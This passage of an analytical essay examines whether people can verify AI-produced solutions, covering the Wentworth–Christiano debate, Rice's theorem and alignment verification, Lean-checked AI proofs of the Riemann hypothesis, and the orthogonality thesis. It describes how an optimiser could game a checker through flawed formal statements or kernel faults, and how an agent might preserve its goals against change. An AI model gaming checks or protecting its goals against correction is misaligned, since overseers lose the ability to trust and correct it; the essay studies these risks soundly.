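Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI models on human preferences, replied in the comments. He said most people's confidence in checking comes from everyday experience, not from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He also thought Wentworth's example depended on judging hard cases that nobody has to accept. Someone who wants a pile of sand more than six inches tall, and receives one that is over by a millionth of an inch, can ask for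 a taller pile. Someone who wants a program that halts can likewise reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

The difficulty of checking an answer also depends partly on whether the solver supplies a certificate, which is extra information that helps verify it. The newsletter Computer Things points out that if a program halts, its author can state how many steps it takes, and a checker can run it for that many steps to confirm this. The method works for ordinary programs, but the number of steps may be too large for it to be practical. Another commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. Anyone can make one by multiplying two large primes, but a person who receives only the product may have to factor it to be sure it is a semiprime. The check is easy if the maker also supplies the two primes.

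Websites already require checkable work in this way. Another commenter observed that most of them do not let users post raw HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to verify that a given piece is harmless. They offer a simpler formatting language in which users can do little damage, but this also prevents users from posting some harmless pages.

Wentworth answered that sending work back helps less if something is searching for work that will fool the checker. He added that reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if overlooking an error carried the death penalty. Christiano responded that on those terms nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. He conceded that it is much harder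 to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, because the defender has to search everywhere for a single flaw that an attacker could have hidden anywhere. But once somebody points to the flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, so AI systems might find flaws for people to confirm.

Christiano asked for an example of a flaw that remains hard to recognise after someone has pointed it out. He had looked at results from a contest for programs that seem innocent but misbehave, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once explained. Wentworth doubted that the shortage of examples meant much, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually becomes known. If he cannot follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making it can still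 prove the point by breaking into the system.

This is reasonable evidence that people can recognise faults that other people hid in short programs. But recognising faults doesn't establish that none are left, which is what someone needs to know before relying on a program. A third commenter raised this difficulty, saying that an AI system that finds one problem after another never gives people grounds to believe that everything is fine.

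Much of the disagreement also depends on which claim people mean. Christiano is interested in whether checking is hard *relative to finding*. In the earlier notation, "checking is easy" means that the effort of checking, c, is no more than the evaluator's budget, B. "Checking is easier than finding" means only that c is less than g, which here stands for the effort the evaluator would need to find a solution unaided. If planning hospital services for a whole country would take a ministry 50 years without AI, and checking a finished plan would take ten, then checking is five times easier than finding, but the ministry still cannot finish it before next year's budget.

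If the checker has the finder's method and computing power, checking a yes-or-no answer is never much harder than finding it, because the checker can run the method again and see whether it gives the same result. A manager who receives a rota from a far more capable system has neither the method nor the computing power, so can't check the rota this way.

Wentworth has shown that nothing about P and NP guarantees that checking is easy in general, and that for some properties it is easy to produce an example but impossible to test every candidate. Christiano has shown that people can avoid many of the impossible tests by accepting only solutions in a form they can check. Neither has shown how often the most useful solutions can be put in that form.

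### Rice's theorem and the claim that nobody can verify alignment

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that the obstacle to deciding whether programs halt also applies to almost every other property of what programs do. According to Rice's theorem, if the behaviour of some programs has a property and the behaviour of others lacks it, no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is more than 100 lines long, which a program can easily check.

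The proof shows that a perfect safety checker could solve the halting problem. Given a rota program known to be safe and any other program x, one can write a combined program that first runs x and, if x finishes, produces rotas exactly as the safe program would. If x halts, the combined program is safe. If x runs forever, the hospital never gets a rota, which it presumably counts as unsafe. A checker that could always tell whether the combined program was safe could therefore always tell whether x halts, which Turing showed no program can do. If the hospital counted producing nothing as safe, the same proof would work with an unsafe rota program in place of the safe one.

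Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to AI. He treats alignment, roughly an AI system's conformity to the constraints people set for it, as a set of behaviours that some programs have and others lack. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned. He then considers ways around the result:

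- *Real machines are finite.* An exhaustive search could in principle settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but in the worst case the search would be hopelessly long. No algorithm can settle whether a property holds across all possible finite configurations.
- *People could certify a system before each change it makes to itself.* No algorithm can decide for every system whether a safety property will survive its next modification.
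- *A second AI could supervise the first.* To audit a fully general system it would have to be just as general, so its own reliability would raise the same problem.
- *People could rely on tests.* For any fixed schedule of finite tests, someone could construct a system that behaves well on every tested input and badly elsewhere.

Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that would be right about every program. A hospital just needs a system it can trust, and it could choose one built together with a proof of its correctness. A commenter on Wentworth's post observed that no general method can decide whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check whether a text is a valid proof that it does. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato draw a related distinction between finding true statements about a program and checking statements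 that someone has supplied. They prove a version of Rice's theorem for both tasks, but conclude that finding is harder.

Gumbau Mezquita calls this approach *proof-carrying code*. The AI system has to attach a proof of safety before it acts. The verifier stays fast, but it blocks safe actions whose proofs are too complex. He argues that no verifier can be at once sound (it never approves anything unsafe), complete (it approves everything safe) and tractable (it finishes in a reasonable time). Requiring proofs means giving up completeness, as Christiano also does when he sends back a program he cannot follow.

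The paper also makes the stronger claim that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if it has stopped changing what it does. This does not follow from the theorem. The makers of a rota program could extend it to a new ward every month, each time proving that it still never assigns anyone more than the legal hours. The guarantee about hours would hold even though the program's behaviour kept changing. Undecidability means that no single method can determine whether every possible change is safe, but people can still allow only the changes they can prove safe.

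The reply has a practical weakness, though. In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow notes that Rice's theorem always applied to programs in general, but people knew how most well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were meant to work. They do not know how neural networks compute their results, and can mostly only observe which outputs follow from which inputs. Training does not produce a proof either. It is therefore more realistic to demand a proof about a model's solution, such as a theorem or a short program, than about the model itself.

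### Fallible checkers and vague criteria

Sending work back until it passes is safe when the check is always correct. If a program verifies proofs correctly, an AI system can submit a million false ones and the program will reject them all. A human reviewer who can miss errors gives much weaker protection.

Suppose a 100-page plan has 20 serious errors scattered at random, and a reviewer has time to read ten randomly chosen pages and catches every error on them. The chance that all 20 errors fall outside those pages is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The reviewer therefore has an 88% chance of finding something wrong, which is a good check on a colleague who submits one honest attempt. But if a system answers each rejection with a new plan that is just as bad, then on average about the eighth plan will pass, with all 20 of its errors intact. Passing the review is then very little evidence that the plan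 is sound. Training on human approval repeats this selection on a far larger scale.

The other difficulty is that checking requires an exact criterion. The definition of NP requires a program that can tell a valid certificate from an invalid one, and proof-carrying code requires an exact statement to prove. "Nobody works more than 48 hours a week" can be such a statement, but "good for patients" cannot, because nobody has a definition of it that a program could apply. The hospital could substitute something exact, such as fewer deaths within 30 days of admission, but a proof would then certify only that the plan scores well on this new specified objective. Gumbau Mezquita's argument also starts from an exact set of acceptable behaviours. This assumption makes the evaluator's task too easy, since people who want an aligned system usually can't write down the set.

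People can still apply a vague criterion to some extent. A doctor who sees that a rota leaves the night shift without an anaesthetist knows it is bad for patients and can convince others in a sentence. This fits Christiano's point that faults are easy to confirm once someone has found them. But the doctor has no equivalent way to confirm that a rota is good for patients, because it must have no such faults, including those that will appear only after months of tiredness and resignations.

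### Where AI is advancing fastest

AI has improved especially quickly on tasks where a program can check the answer, partly because developers can train models directly on such checks, without the noise of a reward model. The clearest example is mathematics. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he dreamed of an AI system that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them, but thought it was a long way off. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves, including a computer-checked one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

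Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They point out that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that systems have made rapid progress on such tasks. In their first evaluations, leading AI agents conducted open-ended research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

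Some of the apparent difference may come from measurement, because progress is easier to see where a program can score it. The rejected papers are better evidence, since experts judged them directly. These are still early results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations with newer models. The results show that AI agents lagged behind on open-ended research, but they include no work too advanced for anyone to judge, since reviewers could recognise how the papers failed.

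This pattern makes it harder to test the first premise, that a strong enough optimiser finds solutions people cannot evaluate. The most impressive AI solutions of 2026 come largely from fields where people could check the answers, partly because being able to check them helped developers train the systems. The Jacobian counterexample shows that a solution can be far beyond what people had managed to find and still be easy to confirm. This does not imply that a superhuman plan for a health service would be as easy to confirm, because the health ministry has no exact criterion and no equivalent of three points to substitute into a formula.

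The premise is therefore too strong if it means that every solution from a sufficiently powerful optimiser will be uncheckable. People can often demand a certificate, and where their criterion is exact, they can reject any solution without one. The premise is most plausible where they cannot state the criterion exactly, or where the only solutions good enough come without a certificate they can check in time. For example, a ministry could demand and get a proof that its 40-year plan trains enough doctors to meet a stated forecast of demand, but it would still have to decide without proof whether to believe the forecast.

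## AI proofs that machines can check and people cannot read

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was hard to find but short enough to check by hand. In November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI model released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was 17 million lines of code, far too long to read. By the next day, the maintainers of the checking software had declared it correct. The case is a good test of the first premise because people could confirm a solution that nobody could follow.

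### How a proof assistant works

The proof is in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof in a formal language. A Lean check involves four things:

- The *library*, Mathlib, is a large collection of definitions and theorems that human experts have reviewed.
- The *statement* is the exact claim, built from such definitions.
- The *proof* is a set of instructions for deriving the statement from axioms and earlier theorems.
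- The *kernel* is a small program that checks each step of the derivation against fixed rules of logic.

Suppose an author wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even, where "even" means equal to some whole number added to itself. The author may assume that a = j + j and b = k + k, and must supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself. The kernel confirms that j + k works and rejects the proof if the author supplies j × k instead, whether the author is a professor or an AI system.

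People who rely on the result have to trust the kernel, the definitions and the statement, but not the author. An author can leave a gap in a proof by typing "sorry", or add an assumption as a new axiom, so careful checkers also list every axiom that the theorem depends on.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly prime numbers occur. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, independently of the others. If the hypothesis is true, the real count of primes up to n differs from the count this model predicts by no more than roughly √n. For n = 1,000,000, the model predicts about 78,627 primes and the real count is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √n is 1,000. Counting primes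 cannot prove the hypothesis, because it covers every n.

Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had announced the Jacobian counterexample, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. It also covers a generalised hypothesis about primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. He had worked on it with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account of who did what in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. For a sum over prime powers up to X, it suggested chaining together about √X theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. A sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts.

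The release consisted of 175,187 Lean files and a four-page note. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) reports that the code was seven times the size of Mathlib and that only one file contained any comments. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Alpöge said he had not posted a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later said this figure was a joke and the real length was about 60,000 pages.

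On the same day, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another attempt, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. One expert had already spent months on it. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil noted that readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). People could soon rely on Alpöge's proof without having read it, but they could not yet rely on Masullo's draft, even though it was readable.

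The certification came on 21 November. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished his own checks the same day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four results:

- All 175,187 files compiled, which means that Lean processed them without errors.
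- The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file when he ran them through it again.
- A second kernel, which other programmers had written independently, found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main results use.

He ran these checks with Claude Code, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped write. But the kernels produced the results, and he published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the checks.

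Volunteers meanwhile tried to shorten the proof. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it and the rest built the mathematical tools that argument needed. Deleting everything the main theorems did not use removed only about 8% of the code, and the result would not compile. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite in two editions, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, while the short edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary computer. The short edition also passed Rubinstein's checks, which used six kernels.

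Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 written pages, but this relies on a page count for the original that Alpöge gave as a joke. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310. Neither number is reliable, because each line of the short edition contains much more than a line of the original.

Guides to the proof have explained its overall plan, but its most difficult part remains mostly in code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into one hard estimate and two better-known steps. The estimate shows that certain sums over primes stay small across long stretches of numbers. A violation of the hypothesis on one side of a line in the plane of complex numbers would eventually make those sums too large, so the estimate rules it out. A known symmetry then rules out violations on the other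 side. Rubinstein's own guide, which he is writing with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hard estimate to 13 simpler hypotheses but does not yet prove any of them outright.

More results have arrived since then. Woit (2026), in *The Singularity*, written on 8 December, lists OpenAI's disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture, which concerns the possible shapes of four-dimensional space, and an anonymous proof about removing sharp points from geometric shapes. Alpöge had also announced solutions to a long list of major problems in number theory. He said the key was finding the right definition, but Woit could not find that definition. Woit complains that mathematicians are mostly getting Lean code they cannot read. In the comments, the mathematician Yiannis Sakellaridis objected that some statements had come without even the Lean files. Nobody can check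 those statements yet, because there is no proof to put into the checking software.

### Buzzard's four questions

Passing a kernel's check is a specified objective, and a system can meet it without giving people what they wanted. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a Xena blog post by the Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes the ways this can happen. Published eight days before Alpöge's release, it sets out four questions to ask about any Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it.

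**Does the Lean statement match the informal one?** Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which he deliberately states wrongly:

*For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed, but it will not compile a proof of it.

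This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the theorem. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the condition were n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, no natural number would satisfy it. Lean would then accept a one-line proof, and a careless reader might think the code had proved Fermat's theorem.

Reading even the statement of a theorem can be a large job. Buzzard describes a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement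 is right is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable evidence for a theorem mathematicians already believed, because a list with a mistake in it would probably be false and so impossible to prove. A proof is much weaker evidence that a new result nobody expected has been stated correctly.

Sometimes the code leaves out the paper's main result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it proved more. Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before it had finished some of the translations into Lean. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean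 code.

**Does the code compile?** Checking this can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He refused to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people reported compiling the Riemann proof.

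Someone could make a familiar-looking theorem trivial to prove by changing a definition deep inside the Lean files. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that stated the Riemann hypothesis and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same statement.

**Does the proof exploit a fault in Lean?** Aaronson notes that faults in Lean's kernel have allowed proofs of 0 = 1 in the past, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly use such a fault to prove something false. The communities therefore exported the Riemann proof as plain data, which could not run hidden code, and gave it to several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.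 A false proof would have to exploit a fault in every checker to get past them all.

Aaronson also observed on 20 November that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, whereas several without one had failed. This record is short and covers only results that people had already examined. The separate checkers are stronger evidence that the Riemann proof is valid.

### The lines that people still have to read

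Once the answers to the other questions are yes, a person who wants to rely on the Riemann proof needs to read only about 20 lines. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. The central one concerns the zeta function ζ, which encodes the primes and takes complex numbers as input, each with a real and an imaginary part. In words, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of ½, unless s is 1 or a negative even number.

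The clause about even numbers is needed because ζ is zero at −2, which would otherwise make the statement false. The clause about 1 is there because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, although in ordinary mathematics ζ has no value at 1. Mathlib's construction happens to give ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. The mathematician David Loeffler left this clause out when he first announced the formal statement, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. The clause makes no difference because Mathlib's value is not 0, but if that value had been 0, the version without the clause would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes.

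The episode is reassuring about the Riemann hypothesis, but it also shows that reading even a one-line statement correctly can take background knowledge of the mathematics involved. Loeffler is an expert, and he still overlooked something. Other experts noticed it because mathematicians have known for well over a century how ζ behaves near 1.

AI systems can help with this job. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates research mathematics into Lean and instructs its model to match the informal theorem to the formal one clause by clause. The model must then check the formal theorem for anything missing from the informal one, such as an extra assumption. An extra assumption makes a theorem weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it.

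### When a written proof and its Lean version differ

Alpöge's proof had no written version that could differ from the code. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, announced in September 2026, has both a written version and a Lean version. It shows that a fluid obeying the equations can reach infinite speeds in a finite time. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two versions and found that the Lean code does not follow the written argument. They say the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct but does not guarantee that the written proof is. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

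Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof of a true claim, that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is actually 1. The correct factorisation is (x + 1)(x − 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

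The translation method makes the Lean proof more likely to depart from the written one. The AI system keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and nothing tests whether the code still follows the written proof's reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma limits how sharply a certain function can vary. To control k derivatives (successive rates of change) of that function, the written version requires information about k + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version requires k + 5, so it proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound in Lean, proved by a different method. These differences don't undermine the main theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on the written one. But a mathematician who wants to use the k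 + 4 version of the lemma in new work has no computer-checked proof of it.

Translating the Lean proof back into English would not remove the difficulty, because someone would still have to check that the English matched. This is already a problem for the Riemann guides. When Rubinstein's draft is finished, mathematicians will have to read it as they would any other paper, because checking the code with the kernels doesn't establish that every sentence in the draft is correct.

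### Whether a proof that nobody understands is worth having

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, treats understanding as a matter of degree and ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are. A readable proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, ranks highest. A new Navier–Stokes proof comes second, with a clear strategy but a paper that still needs proper writing. Alpöge's proof, which exists only in Lean, comes last. All three results have Lean code, so the ranking does not reflect how certain they are.

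In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that certainty is not enough and that mathematicians have always valued proofs as things they can understand and share. A proof gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anybody's word, because in principle the reader can go through it alone. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that formal proofs can help to remove them. But they reject the idea that a formal proof is therefore the ideal even if no one can learn anything from it.

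Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a related argument about OpenAI's October papers in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He describes a proof as a dialogue between someone making a claim and a sceptic who resists it until the argument forces them to accept it. Lean automates the sceptic's role. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he hasn't been through the struggle that would convince him personally. For example, someone who tries and fails to imagine a straight line crossing a circle three times learns why it can't happen, which they wouldn't learn from a message that the proof has compiled.

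The complaint about authority seems overstated. Mathematicians already take most of their subject on trust, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge, because nobody can work through every proof outside their own field. The authority here is also unusually open to challenge, since anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the checks, and a sceptic who distrusts the kernel can write another.

The complaint about understanding is harder to answer, because for many problems understanding was the reason to want a proof. Tao (2026) gave the Navier–Stokes problem as an example on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution. Engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience how well their calculations work, so a proof would not radically change those calculations. The problem mattered mainly because work on it might produce new ideas, and Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated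 solution could spoil it for that purpose. Once a famous problem is solved, people may have less reason to develop the methods that a human solution would have needed.

Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. The first few weeks suggest that parts of this could go faster. The Riemann proof became about 230 times shorter in five days, and AI systems are helping to write the guides. Not all AI proofs are obscure, either. A commenter on Woit's post who had worked through the recent proof of VP ≠ VNP was surprised by how beautiful it was. But shortening the Riemann proof's code does not explain its ideas, and no one has yet published a complete readable account of it.

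Alpöge's proof passed Lean's check but gave mathematicians little of the insight they had hoped for, and they said so the same day. Because everyone could see what was missing, the proof differs from the solutions described in the conclusion of the argument about optimisers, whose faults people do not notice.

### Tasks without a formal statement

The Riemann case shows that people can use machines to check a solution they cannot read. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". How reassuring the case is therefore depends on how many of the tasks people care about have a definite test.

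Some practical tasks can come close. The hospital could describe its emergency department in Lean, with assumptions about how often patients arrive and how long treatment takes. It could then reject any rota that came without a proof that no patient waits more than four hours. Lean's kernel would check the proof however long it was, and a manager would not need to understand it.

But it would become much harder to tell whether the formal statement matches the intended one. Suppose waiting time is defined to start when a clerk registers the patient. A rota that leaves the registration desk short of staff could then satisfy the theorem while a queue forms outside the door. The proof would be valid and use no false assumptions, so the kernel would correctly accept it.

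Mathematicians have several protections against this kind of mistake that the hospital lacks. They agree on what their terms mean, and Mathlib contains definitions that experts have reviewed. They also know many facts that a correct definition must reproduce, which is how Buzzard and Ellenberg caught the missing clause about 1. There is no such library for good medical care. It took 10,000 lines to state the Hodge conjecture formally. A formal account of what patients need would have to cover far more, and people disagree about what it should include.

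A loose definition would also make the system's task easier, because more rotas would satisfy it. If the system searches for any rota with a valid proof, it may find one that qualifies only because the definition is wrong, and the check would not reject it.

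## Capability and goals

The argument's second premise is that a system's capability does not determine what it pursues. If so, the hospital could not avoid the problem of definitions just by using a system clever enough to know what good care is.

A system's *goal* is what it aims at, and its *capability* is how well it attains that goal. One way to identify the goal is to change the system's circumstances and see what it restores. Suppose several nurses call in sick, and the rota system rearranges the shifts to make the average wait as short as before, letting rest periods and fairness change in any way that helps. Its goal is then a short average wait, whatever its makers intended. This describes how the system behaves and does not depend on whether it has wishes or feelings.

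An AI system can produce bad results because it lacks capability or because it has the wrong goal. For example, it could produce a rota that exhausts nurses because it cannot predict exhaustion, or because it predicts exhaustion accurately but gives it no weight. Better predictions would help only in the first case.

A system's goal can also differ from both U and V. The hospital writes down U and wants V, but people have to examine the system's behaviour or inner workings to discover what it steers towards.

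### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

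The "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent system that could modify itself, and whose goal was to be stupid, might not stay intelligent for long.

People have read at least three claims into the thesis:

- *Such systems are possible.* A highly capable system could pursue a strange or harmful goal.
- *They are no harder to build.* Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* calls this the strong form. Building an intelligent agent with some goal involves no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve the goal.
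- *Training tends to produce them.* Developers who use current methods will usually end up with capable systems whose goals they did not want.

Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He adds in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that discussions of AI risk establish this possibility but then rely on a stronger claim, which exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. The criticism is fair where discussions do this, since showing that a system is possible doesn't establish how likely it is.

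The second premise need only be that people's methods could actually produce capable systems with unwanted goals, not that they usually would. Mere conceivability is not enough, because a system that is only conceivable threatens nobody. The premise only blocks the inference from "this system is very capable" to "this system will pursue what we meant". Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the thesis the same limited role in the case for catastrophic risk. Training a very intelligent system does not guarantee that it will value human welfare, but a separate premise has to establish that giving it the right values is difficult. Tarsney is unsure whether that separate premise will turn out to be true.

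### Why capability might leave the goal open

One argument goes back to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers move from statements about what *is* to statements about what *ought* to be without explaining the step. A system may know that a rota will cause three extra medication errors a month. This counts against the rota only for someone who already wants fewer errors. A more capable system will predict the errors more accurately, but predicting them does not give it a reason to avoid them.

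Hume also held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks this supports the thesis, but he does not rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate action by themselves, an intelligent system might have desires strong enough to override them. It might also become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires.

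Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, based a 2013 argument on a hypothetical planning program whose goal can be replaced. The program predicts the consequences of each plan, scores them against its goal, and chooses the plan with the highest score. Replacing the goal doesn't affect the program's skill at predicting and searching. The nurse-rostering procedure of Li and colleagues comes close to this design. If the hospital reversed the preference costs, the procedure would search just as thoroughly for rotas that go against the nurses' preferences.

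Arbital makes a similar point using people instead of a program. If an alien credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make many. They can reason well about paperclips without caring about them, so such reasoning doesn't require any particular final goal.

These arguments are convincing for systems whose goal can be replaced separately. Current language models have no separate goal component. Any goals they have are in the same weights as their knowledge, and training changes both together. The more serious objections concern systems like these.

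### Would a wiser system see what is good?

Some philosophers believe that there are moral truths and that anyone who fully understood them would be moved to act on them. If they are right, a sufficiently rational system would come to want good care, whatever its makers had written down.

Bostrom replies that the thesis concerns intelligence, and that rationality in this richer sense may require more. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, a system could be excellent at finding means to its ends but lack whatever faculty reveals moral truth. Someone who believes in moral truths that motivate could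 still be right, but would have to explain why skill at planning would bring that faculty with it.

A more practical version of the objection does not depend on moral truth. Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, calls it the intelligence-completeness thesis. It holds that a truly intelligent agent looks far ahead, considers everyone affected and avoids irreversible losses, because all of these affect whether it can achieve its goal. The rota system would have a reason to protect the nurses' health if exhausted nurses resigned and their resignations lengthened the queue. But it would protect their health only as far as doing so kept the queue short. If tired nurses worked just as fast and never resigned, it would no longer have this reason.

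Chang gives a different answer. He distinguishes intelligence, the ability to optimise for a given goal, from wisdom, the ability to judge whether anyone should optimise for that goal at all. He supports the distinction partly by citing Bostrom's thesis, which assumes the point in dispute. His better evidence is that language models have become far more capable within a few years and still show faults such as sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

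Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They think its first premise, that AI may become so intelligent that people lose control of it, requires *general* intelligence. Its second premise, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given end. If the premises concern different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. One might add that a system intelligent enough to escape human control should also be able to consider whether its goal is worth pursuing.

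A system probably could question its goal, but it would need some standard by which to judge it. If the standard is the goal itself, the goal will usually pass. A system whose goal is short waits can work out that waits would be longer if it dropped that goal. Bostrom gives this as a reason to expect agents to protect their final goals, though he lists exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal to win other people's trust. Whether a system can question its goal also matters less to the argument about uncheckable solutions than to arguments about losing control. A system that only answers requests and cannot reflect on anything could still return a rota that is bad in ways nobody can see.

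### Are goals and intelligence really separate?

Jessica Taylor, a writer on AI and decision theory, rejects the strong form of orthogonality in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She also rejects the opposite view, which she calls the diagonality thesis, that final goals converge on one point as intelligence increases. She points out that the rules of rational choice do not determine even an ideal reasoner's utility function (how much it values each outcome). She thinks agents do not divide neatly into values, which intelligence leaves unchanged, and beliefs, which it improves.

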